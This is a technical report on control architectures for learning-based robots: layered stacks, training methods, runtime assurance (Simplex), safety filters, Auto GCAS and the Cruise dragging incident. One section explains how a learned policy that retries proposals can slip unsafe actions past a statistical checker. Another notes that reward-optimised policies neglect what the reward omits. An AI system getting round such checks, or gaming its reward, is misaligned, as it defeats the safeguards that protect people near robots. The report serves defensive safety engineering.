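# Control architectures for learning-based robots and the safety of their learned behaviour

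## How robots are controlled and where learning enters

A robot's control architecture is the arrangement of programs and circuits that turns sensor measurements into motor movement. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the control rules by hand, and other engineers could read and test them one by one. Robots increasingly act on a learned *policy* instead. A policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next, and a learned one is usually a neural network with millions or billions of internal numbers set by training on data. Developers don't specify how such a network responds to a particular kitchen or warehouse aisle, and they can't check all its responses in advance. The safety of a learning-based robot therefore depends partly on the training and partly on the checkers, filters, backup controllers, stop circuits and human supervisors around the policy,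 any of which may limit or override it while the robot runs. This report uses *task policy* for the policy that does the robot's job, as distinct from the parts that guard it.

### State, action and the feedback loop

The *state* of a robot at time t, written sₜ, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles and speeds, the position of a nearby person, or the weight of a cup in the gripper. The *action* aₜ is the command sent to the motors, or to a lower layer of control that drives them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent how the robot and its surroundings respond as a probability distribution over next states, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

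No robot can measure its state completely, so its policy π must choose each action as aₜ = π(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of earlier actions and of observations such as camera images and joint readings. The missing information matters for safety. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and that reaching for the object may hide it from the camera.

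After each action the sensors measure again, and the next action depends on the new measurement. This is a *feedback loop*, and the *control rate* is the number of times it runs per second, in hertz (Hz). At 200 Hz a new command arrives every 5 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at one metre per second travels 5 millimetres. At 8 Hz the same hand travels 12.5 centimetres between commands. Balance and contact need a fast loop, but a slow one is enough for recognising which object is the teapot. China's standards for humanoid robots set limits on timing.

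### From a single plan to layers

Until about 1985, most researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts that ran in sequence. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes this sense-plan-act design, in which sensing built a model of the world, a planner used the model to compute a course of action, and an execution system carried it out. Information flowed only from sensing to planning to execution. The world could change during planning and invalidate the plan, and if one step had an unexpected outcome, the later steps ran in the wrong context. Gat describes a researcher chasing the robot to press its emergency stop when such failures occurred.

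Rodney Brooks proposed the best-known alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). His *subsumption* architecture stacks simple control programs, each of which connects sensors to motors by itself. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's output, but the lower layer keeps running. Brooks's slides of the same title (2021) list eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects, wandering without hitting things and exploring, and ending with reasoning about how objects behave. Subsumption robots moved quickly through cluttered rooms, while robots that relied on planning were delayed by computation. But the approach reached a limit. Its most ambitious robot, Herbert, was designed to fetch soda cans from offices, and Gat found no record of it ever completing the task without a fault.

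Gat quotes the criticism that subsumption lets higher layers override lower ones, when sometimes the lower layer should override the higher one. Many protective mechanisms on learning-based robots let the lower layer do this. For example, a safety filter can replace an action that the task policy has already chosen.

Around 1990 several groups independently arrived at a design with three layers. The *controller*, at the bottom, runs fast feedback loops and stores as little as possible. The *sequencer* uses memory of what has happened so far to select which behaviour the controller should run. The *deliberator* handles planning, which is slow and involves predicting the future. Gat justified this division by arguing that stored information goes stale, so it should be confined to layers that can cope with that. He also required controller algorithms to "fail cognizantly", meaning that they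 detect when they fail, because no algorithm on a real robot can avoid failing altogether. Learned policies do not come with this property, since a neural network returns an action for every input, even an unfamiliar one.

### The stack on a current robot

Today's humanoids keep the layers but use neural networks for most of them. *Introducing Helix 02*, a January 2026 announcement from the Californian robot maker Figure, describes three networks that run one above the other. Figure gave the rate of the slowest network a year earlier in *Helix*, its announcement of the system's first version. Below the networks, motor drives called joint servos hold each joint to its command. Figure's announcements give no rate for the servos, so the last row of the table uses a value common in motor drives.

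| Layer | What it puts out | Rate | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model ("System 2") | A list of numbers that encodes the present goal | 7–9 Hz (first version) | 110–140 ms |
| Motion policy ("System 1") | A target for every joint | 200 Hz | 5 ms |
| Whole-body controller ("System 0") | Actuator commands that also keep the robot balanced | 1,000 Hz | 1 ms |
| Joint servos | Motor current | Several thousand Hz or more | Well under 1 ms |

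The upper two layers together form a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot motions. The two layers run asynchronously. In the first Helix, System 2 writes its latest output to shared memory whenever it finishes, and System 1 reads whatever is there, even if the scene has changed since. Figure trained the two networks with a delay between their inputs to match the lag that occurs in use.

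This stack is harder to check than Gat's for two reasons. First, Gat's sequencer passed the controller named behaviours, such as following a wall, which an engineer could log and inspect, whereas System 2 passes a vector that can't be put into words. Second, System 0 uses a network of ten million parameters for balance and coordination. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, in which a reviewer could trace a fall to a particular line.

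*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a separate reasoning model plans the task, hands steps to a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the whole body, and tracks progress. The reasoning model can also bring the robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close. The model card for a smaller version, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), recommends supplementing the VLA with a reasoning model for dangers that depend on meaning, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and protective functions in the hardware.

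### How developers train a policy

The most direct method is *imitation*. People operate the robot remotely while a computer records pairs of observation o and action a. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize the average squared difference ‖π_θ(o) − a‖² between the network's action and the recorded one. Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of such recordings with an objective of this kind.

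A policy trained on squared error can fail when demonstrators act differently in the same situation, because it learns the average of their actions. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average leads straight into it. Gao and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. On a task of inserting a part with one millimetre of tolerance, a policy trained on squared error succeeded in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 83.3% for one that learned to score candidate actions and pick the best.

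*Diffusion policies* and the related *flow-matching* policies address the same problem by generating actions from random noise. A flow-matching policy starts from a random sequence of actions A⁰ and improves it in small steps, Aᵏ⁺¹ = Aᵏ + δ·v_θ(Aᵏ, o), where the network v_θ gives the direction towards actions like the demonstrated ones and δ is the step size. The policy π₀ takes ten steps. Depending on the noise, the policy can take the left-hand or the right-hand route rather than the average of the two. The same scene can therefore produce different actions on different runs, so one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Gao and colleagues add that the training objective does not guarantee that the policy covers every demonstrated strategy, and that a policy may still switch strategies halfway through a movement.

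Developers build VLAs by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot data. The order and mixture of the training data matter a good deal. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) reports that a VLA from researchers at Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia lost its ability to understand and produce text when they tuned it on robot data alone.

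*Reinforcement learning* dispenses with demonstrated actions and works from a score. The robot tries things, each step t earns a reward rₜ, and training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected total

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Trial and error damages hardware and endangers bystanders, so developers mostly run it in simulation. Figure trained System 0 in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, using over 1,000 hours of human motion as the pattern to follow, and varied the simulated conditions widely so that the result would carry over to real machines. Learning on a real robot is possible too. Gao and colleagues cite one method, HIL-SERL, that raised average success from 49.7% to 100% with people stepping in to correct the robot, though they note that exploration of this kind still needs human oversight and physical safeguards.

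### Why learned policies fail

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. Its measured effects on current systems are large. When simulated scenes changed from tidy to randomised, the version of NEO-VLA trained on robot data alone succeeded in 10.7% of attempts, while the version also trained on general image-and-text data succeeded in 69.4%. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that another model succeeded in 92.08% of attempts on the same benchmark in tidy scenes and 68.88% in randomised ones.

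Results from real homes are similar. In September 2026, Figure tested robots running Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, in 30 homes from which it had collected no data. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the robots completed whole tasks, such as making a bed, in 56% of attempts. Without its new pretraining on human activity, the same system completed 8%. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) confirms that Figure kept the task data, architecture, training and evaluation the same for both versions. Broader data evidently helps a great deal, but the robots still failed to complete the task in 44% of attempts. Policies for balance and walking have a similar problem. Writing about the humanoid industry in general, 赵 (2026) says in *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型* that policies from simulation lose much of their stability under real loads and on uneven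 ground.

A policy can also create its own distribution shift. Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the demonstrators visited. One error may take it somewhere they never went, where in the worst case every later action is also wrong. Over T steps there are about εT chances of a first error, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of bad actions can grow as εT². Five seconds of control at 200 Hz is 1,000 steps, and at that length an error rate of one in a thousand gives a bound of 1,000 bad actions, which is every step. In practice most small errors are recoverable, so the bound is far too pessimistic. Errors can still compound, however, and DAgger counters this by training the policy on an expert's labels for the situations the policy itself reaches. This reduces the growth to about εT under favourable assumptions, including an expert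 who can supply good labels and a network able to fit them.

Errors also accumulate across the stages of a job. In Figure's demonstration, Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 separate actions. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently and with no recovery, the robot would complete the sequence 54% of the time; at 99.9%, it would do so 94% of the time. Figure says Helix 02 recovered from some errors, which would raise these completion rates by an unknown amount. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave neither error rates nor the number of attempts the footage took.

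Reinforcement learning optimises only what the reward measures. A simulator can easily compute the distance between a gripper and a cup, but judging whether the cup is clean, or whether the person reaching for it feels hurried, requires other evidence. A policy that scores well may have neglected both. Learned rewards do not remove this problem, because optimisation can drive a policy into situations where the learned reward is wrong.

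### Handing over a cup

A humanoid robot might be told to hand a woman in an armchair her tea. The slow model must work out which of several cups is hers and account for what the instruction leaves out: the tea is hot, the handle should face her, and one of her hands is weak. If it picks the wrong cup, the layers below will deliver it even if they work perfectly.

The motion policy then closes the gripper but misses the object. Gao and colleagues, who use a cup as their running example, list three possible causes: the position estimate may be out of date, the grip may not suit the cup, or the movement may have come too late. An observer would see the same missed grasp in each case, and fixing one cause does not fix the others.

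On the second try the robot lifts the cup and extends its arm. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path, selects it, and then has too little time to stop. Here the obstacle could be the woman's other hand, which the cup hides from the camera. The outstretched arm also shifts the robot's weight towards her, and the whole-body controller has to compensate. When she takes hold and pulls, the controller has to handle a force that its simulator may have represented badly. If the robot loses its balance at this moment, it will fall onto the seated woman. The joint servos can't prevent any of this, because they follow the commands they receive even when those commands are harmful.

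The robot's last step is to let go of the cup. Contact with the person's fingers does not show that she is holding it. The network in the first version of Helix also output an estimate of the percentage of the task completed. On a robot built that way, an overestimate could make the hand open too early.

### Kinds of safety and grades of evidence

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, distinguishes four kinds of safety, and the handover involves all of them. *Physical safety* concerns harm to people, objects, the surroundings or the robot itself, such as a scald or a fall. *Procedural safety* concerns the order of steps and the conditions each one needs. For example, the robot must not release the cup before the woman has it. *Operational safety* means avoiding situations in which continuing autonomously is no longer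 justified, such as when the arm keeps moving while a blanket covers the camera. *Semantic safety* concerns harm that depends on what instructions and objects mean. Delivering somebody else's medicine would violate it, even if the delivery were gentle and collision-free. An early semantic mistake can cause physical harm many steps later, which is why Kim and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system.

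Evidence for a safety claim can be graded as a formal guarantee, statistical support or an empirical result. A *formal guarantee* is a proof that a violation cannot occur within an explicit model and set of constraints, e.g. that a robot arm never exceeds a given speed near a person. It holds only as far as the model matches the real arm and the person's real position. *Statistical support* is a bound on the probability of failure, e.g. the rate at which an alarm misses a dangerous situation. The bound no longer applies when conditions differ from those the calculation was based on. An *empirical result* is what happened in particular tests. It requires the fewest assumptions about how the robot works but gives no assurance about rare cases the tests left out.

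Every success rate given above for a learned policy is an empirical measure of whether the robot finished the job. But a robot that fails to fold a towel has usually harmed nobody, while one that completes a handover may have come within a centimetre of the woman's face. Kim and colleagues therefore count robustness as evidence of safety only where the test tracks a hazard such as collision, excessive force or failed recovery. Evidence about one layer also does not transfer to another. For example, a proof that the plan puts the steps in the right order does not limit the gripper's force.

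## Putting a checker and a fallback controller around a learned policy

Developers can't check every response of a learned policy in advance, so one approach to safety is not to rely on them. In this approach, called *runtime assurance*, a small program checks each command before it reaches the motors, and a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the command would be too dangerous. The safety argument then depends only on the small program and the trusted controller, which people can analyse, and allows for any output from the learned policy.

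### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Its original purpose was to let engineers safely change a machine's control software while the machine was running, as Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) explain in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*.

Lui Sha, one of its inventors, later presented the idea as a general way of using software that nobody can verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast one. A verified program lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and then checks in a single pass that the result is in order.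 If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

There is often no quick way to test whether a robot's command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still cope with the state the command would lead to. If it could, the command is safe to execute even if its quality is unknown.

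In a Simplex system for a learning-based robot, the task policy proposes an action and the monitor predicts the state that would result. If the fallback controller could recover from that state, the action goes to the motors. Otherwise, a switching rule gives control to the fallback. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this system to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and identifies the switching logic as the main difficulty in the design.

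Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control across a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same structure for machines that run on large pretrained models. Its design has a Simplex layer with a verified safe controller at the bottom, and it requires that the pretrained models not control the machine directly. Current VLAs do not meet that requirement, because their purpose is to produce motion.

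### Why safety carries over from each step to the next

Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the action the fallback controller would take in s. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the fallback's *recoverable region* R as the largest set of states that contains no failure and that the fallback never leaves, so f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is in R. The monitor approves an action a only if f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise the robot executes β(s).

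Safety follows by induction. The robot starts in R. Suppose it is still in R at step t. If the monitor approves the policy's action, the next state is in R, because the monitor approves only actions that keep the robot there. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback keeps the robot in R. The robot therefore stays in R at every step, and since R contains no failure state, it never fails.

This argument holds however the task policy chooses its actions. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, prove a more general version that allows for bounded disturbances, such as wind, and for incomplete knowledge of the state. The proof requires only that the fallback remain available, and they note that it may never run.

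The argument doesn't show that the robot will do anything useful. A robot that brakes at the start and never moves again also satisfies it, so a design's practical value depends on how large R is and how rarely the monitor has to reject an action.

### A robot that has to brake

When the fallback is simply to brake, one formula describes the recoverable region. Take a wheeled robot that moves at v = 1.5 m/s towards an obstacle 0.6 m away. It brakes at a = 3 m/s² and needs τ = 0.1 s to react, during which it keeps its speed. Its stopping distance is

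d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 m.

The robot can still stop, with 7.5 cm to spare. Suppose the task policy proposes to continue at the same speed, and the monitor runs every 0.1 s. By the next check the robot would be 0.45 m from the obstacle but would need 0.525 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 0.67 m/s even under full braking. The monitor must therefore refuse the action now, although the robot can still stop and would not hit the obstacle during the next 0.1 s. At this speed, the monitor can approve another cycle only when the obstacle is at least 0.675 m away.

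A faster monitor can let the robot come closer. At 200 Hz the robot covers only 7.5 mm between checks, so the threshold drops to 0.5325 m and the same proposal passes.

The distance in the formula must be one the robot can rely on. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that needs 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, including a 0.2 m margin. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, it should not proceed, however confident the task policy is. Hsu and colleagues give a rule for unmapped rooms based on the same idea: the robot may take an action only if it could afterwards brake to a stop within space it has already seen to be free. Newly seen free space can only add to the robot's options, so by induction it can always brake safely. The proof assumes that nothing else in the room moves, which is seldom true of a home.

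### What can break the argument

The induction fails if the task policy can command the motors without going through the monitor. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that supervises it. A layered robot may have another learned controller below the monitor. If a monitor on Figure's robot approved joint targets from the System 1 motion policy, a learned whole-body controller would still convert them into actuator commands, and it could turn an approved target into a movement that the monitor would have refused. The monitor must either check the final commands or use a model that covers what the lower network might do.

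The reaction time τ has to include the worst-case times for sensing, computation and the handover of control. If the robot in the example takes 0.2 s to react instead of 0.1 s, its stopping distance grows to 0.675 m and it hits the obstacle.

The fallback must also work in the conditions where the robot needs it. On a wet floor that reduces braking to 2 m/s², the same robot needs 0.7125 m to stop. A fallback is harder to design for a humanoid, because a walking robot that suddenly locks its joints may fall on someone. In the classic design, engineers prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof, so developers can use fallbacks that work well but are hard to analyse, including neural networks. In one of the paper's case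 studies, neural networks control a group of F-16 aircraft, which provably avoid collisions even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

Finally, the monitor needs a sound model and a correct estimate of the current state. An error in the estimate can pass through every layer, as Or describes. For example, the planner may propose a shortcut because the map is out of date or a pallet hides part of the aisle. A check on the instruction finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", the low-level controller accepts the speed because the map shows free floor, and no component reports a fault. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the layers below don't treat a guess as a fact. This helps only when the software can detect the failure.

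### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots, has the clearest record of saving lives of any runtime assurance system. It compares an aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It needs no action from the pilot, who may be unconscious.

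Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service with the US Air Force in late 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is also going to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

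Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The system is credited with saving 13 pilots, but that count does not show how often it pulled up needlessly, which matters because pilots distrust a system that interferes. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

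Auto GCAS has advantages that a household robot lacks. The terrain is mapped and does not move, engineers know the aircraft's dynamics precisely, and one manoeuvre works almost everywhere. The pilot can also deliberately override the system, and the recovery argument does not cover that case.

### Returning control to a neural network

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that proposed an unsafe command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it, which is impractical for a robot that has to finish a task. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture adds a rule for returning control to the learned controller and retrains its network while the fallback controller is running.

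The test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The rover could brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s in 0.2 m. With a required clearance of 0.2 m and a 1 cm allowance for gaps between its sensors, it needed 0.41 m of free distance at that speed to remain recoverable. The network got control back only when the free distance was at least 0.81 m, and the gap between the two thresholds kept control from switching back and forth between the network and the fallback controller.

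While the fallback drove, the network kept proposing actions that the rover did not carry out. Phan and colleagues simulated where each action would have led, and training heavily penalized those the monitor would have rejected. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. After about 71,000 training updates, they ran the network by itself from 1,000 starting points. It reached the target in 970 runs, up from 865 before retraining. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100, and those 8 would still have needed the fallback.

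The second case, an artificial pancreas, has a weaker fallback. It can only switch off the insulin pump and can't remove insulin the patient has already received. The monitor must block a dose well before blood sugar falls too low, for the same reason that the braking robot must stop early.

A checker that corrects a policy's actions during training without penalizing it can also leave the policy dependent on correction. When Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained only on the replacements, the resulting networks proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs of a pendulum-balancing task. Networks penalized for proposing such actions during training proposed none in the tests.

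### A standard for aircraft

Aviation has a published standard for this architecture, ASTM F3269. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. Developers normally show that aircraft software is safe by following strict procedures while designing it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative for functions that are too complex for those procedures or were not developed under them.

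The aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace applied the earlier edition to learned components in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). The paper accepts that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety. The standard is only a framework, so the developer of each aircraft still has to show that the monitor reacts in time and the fallback works.

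### Why a policy that retries can defeat its checker

In the classic design, the policy proposes one action per step, but learned policies can easily propose many. For example, a robot with a flow-matching policy can generate another action when its first proposal fails the check. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can undermine a checker that looks reliable.

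Suppose the checker is a statistical test that wrongly approves an unsafe action with probability α, say 5%, and every action the policy can propose in the present state is unsafe. The policy proposes one action after another, and the robot executes the first that passes. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least one of k unsafe actions passes is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Without independence, it can be as high as kα, up to a maximum of 100%. If the tests always err together, retrying does not increase the chance.

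| Actions tried | Tests err together | Tests err independently | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

If a learned policy's proposals vary enough, an unsafe one can pass the checker without any deception by the policy. The same problem arises when a planner generates many candidates and picks the highest-scoring one that passes.

In their first theorem, Wan and colleagues identify what the checker has to guarantee instead. Let A(s) be the set of actions that are *viable* in state s, meaning that they cause no violation and leave the fallback able to recover. Before each decision, the checker computes a set Â of approved actions. The policy may choose any action in Â, and if it chooses anything else, the fallback takes over. The checker must ensure that Â has a low probability of containing even one action outside A(s). Wan and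 colleagues call such a checker *setwise sound*.

If the robot executes a non-viable action chosen by the policy, that action must have been in the set Â, so the set was faulty. Conversely, if the set contains a non-viable action, some policy would choose it. The highest probability of executing a non-viable action, across all possible policies, therefore equals the probability that the set is faulty. This makes setwise soundness both necessary and sufficient for limiting non-viable actions, whatever the policy does. It is not strictly necessary for avoiding harm, because an action without a safety certificate may turn out to be harmless.

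Over a period of T decisions, the probability of a safety violation is at most

ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η,

where ᾱₜ is an upper limit on the risk of a faulty set at step t. The term η is the remaining risk in the design itself, including the fallback. The bound stays the same if developers retrain the policy or replace it halfway through a job, even with one designed to cause harm. A poor policy makes the fallback run more often but does not raise the bound. For robot makers who update their networks frequently, this is the main attraction: a new network would need no new safety argument as long as the checker, the state estimator and the fallback stayed the same.

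The policy must not be able to bypass the checker or loosen the check through its outputs. For example, if the checker skipped the check whenever the policy reported high confidence, a bad policy could avoid it by reporting high confidence every time.

The sum also grows quickly. At 200 decisions per second, a robot makes 720,000 in an hour, so a risk of one in a million at each step would add up to 72%. Wan and colleagues avoid this by including the statistical uncertainty in the state estimate. The estimator supplies a range of possible states C, with a probability of at most Γ that the true state falls outside it at any time during the whole period. The checker then approves only actions that are viable in every state in C, using a fixed calculation without random sampling. The bound becomes Γ + η, however many decisions the robot makes. Such a range is hard to construct because it has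 to hold for every policy that might be in control, and data from runs with one policy are not enough to establish that.

The classic Simplex guarantee is the special case of the theorem with one proposal per step and a perfectly known state. The theorem assumes a single checker on the path to the motors, and it does not show how to compute viable actions for a robot with dozens of joints. Wan and colleagues report no robot experiments.

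### What no checker can decide from ambiguous measurements

Wan and colleagues' second theorem concerns states that the sensors can't tell apart. Consider again the robot that hands a woman her tea. In state x her free hand lies in her lap, and the arm can safely extend at normal speed. In state x′ the hand is behind the cup, where the camera can't see it, and the same movement would hit it. The theorem states that

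ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the limit on the risk of a faulty approved set in x′, and β is the probability that the checker needlessly withholds the movement in x. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the available data distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

If the camera image is the same in both states, δ is 0. A checker that allows the movement in 95% of cases when the hand is in her lap must then also allow it in at least 95% of cases when the hand is behind the cup. If a second sensor raises δ to 0.6, the second figure is still at least 35%. To reduce these dangerous approvals to 1% while keeping the 95%, the robot would need δ of at least 0.94. The proof uses only the similarity of the data in the two states, so these limits apply to any algorithm. More measurements help only if they differ between the two states.

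Safe operation is still possible. Designers can rule out the dangerous state beforehand, for instance with a handover tray that keeps hands away from the arm. The robot can also choose a movement that is safe in both states, such as extending the arm very slowly, or switch to the fallback controller, provided the fallback is safe in both states. Each option makes the robot somewhat less useful.

### When the fallback causes the harm

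Standards for automated driving require a vehicle to start a fallback when it approaches or leaves its *operational design domain*, the conditions it is designed to handle safely. As Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, the vehicle typically performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Vehicles commonly do this by pulling over and stopping at the kerb.

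On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h and severely injuring her.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after such a collision. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

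Pulling over makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, but it is a safe fallback only if nobody is under the car or in its way. In terms of the recovery argument, the taxi was outside the region from which this manoeuvre was safe, and it started pulling over because its estimate of the state was wrong. In Wan and colleagues' bound, such an error would be counted in η, the part of the risk that designers must settle beforehand.

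California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operation nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that cars would stay where they were after certain collisions. The federal road safety regulator later fined Cruise $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its first reports of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

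The software change removed the response that had injured the woman, but staying put can also be dangerous in some places, such as a railway crossing or a fast lane. To choose between the two responses, the car still has to recognise what it has hit and where it is.

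## Correcting single actions with reachability values and barrier functions

Stopping distance is enough to judge whether an action is safe for a wheeled robot whose only fallback is to brake. Most robots have more ways to avoid failure, and no ready formula covers them. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes, for every state, how close the robot will come to failure if it responds as well as it can. A *control barrier function* limits how fast the robot may approach failure, so a safety filter can adjust an action slightly instead of handing control to a fallback.

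### When a state is already unsafe

The formulas here follow control engineers in writing x for the state and u for the action. The *failure set* F contains the states the robot must never enter, such as those in which its arm presses against a person's face. A robot that is outside F now may still be unable to stay outside it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

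*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, compares several filters on a pendulum that a motor at its base holds upright. The pendulum weighs 2 kg, is 1 m long and may lean by up to 0.3 radians, or 17°. The motor can exert at most 3 newton-metres (N·m). At a lean of θ, gravity exerts a torque of about 20 sin θ N·m, which exceeds the motor's limit beyond about 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians is within the permitted range, but gravity exerts about 4 N·m on it, so it will fall out of that range whatever the motor does. A humanoid that leans too far beyond its feet has the same problem.

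A set of states is *controlled-invariant* if some controller can keep the robot inside it forever. A *safe set* is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. A small safe set can prevent a robot from doing any useful work, so designers want the *maximal safe set* Ω*, which contains every state from which some controller could avoid failure forever. The recoverable region of every fallback controller lies inside Ω*.

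The *least restrictive filter* allows an action whenever the next state is certain to be in Ω*, and otherwise substitutes an action that keeps the robot there. Hsu and colleagues prove that the best safe policy performs as well with this filter as without it. A policy that is always safe never proposes an action that takes the robot out of Ω*, so the filter never changes its actions. One team can therefore build the filter from F and the robot's physics without knowing the tasks, while another trains the task policy without considering safety.

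This separation result applies to the best possible policy. A policy trained without the filter may perform worse once the filter corrects its actions, because the corrections can cause distribution shift.

### A game against the worst disturbance

To compute Ω*, engineers first choose a *margin function* g(x), which is negative inside F and positive outside it. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. They then compute a *value* V(x), the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible while disturbances are as bad as possible. A disturbance w can be wind, a slippery floor or an error in the model. The calculation starts at the end of a planning period of H steps and works backwards:

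V_H(x) = g(x)

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }

Here f(x, u, w) is the next state. For each action, the inner minimum finds the disturbance with the worst outcome, and the maximum selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The outer minimum keeps the present margin if it is smaller than all later ones, because moving away later does not undo a collision.

The recursion describes a game in which the disturbance moves second, in response to the robot's action. Wind does not actually respond to a robot's choices, but Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, justify the assumption on the grounds that a guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whichever action the robot takes. Rufus Isaacs developed the underlying theory at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. He showed that computing how close a pursuer gets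 to an evader is enough to determine whether the pursuer catches it.

As an example of the recursion, suppose a robot is d cells from a wall and moves v cells per step. In each step it can change its speed by at most one and then moves at the new speed. The margin is d, and a negative d means the robot has hit the wall. Suppose d = 2 and v = 3.

- With no steps left, the value is the present margin, 2.
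- With one step left, the robot slows to 2 and uses up the remaining distance, so the value is 0.
- With two steps left, it slows to 2 and then to 1, and the second move takes it into the wall. The value is −1.
- With more steps left, it stops after that, and the value stays at −1.

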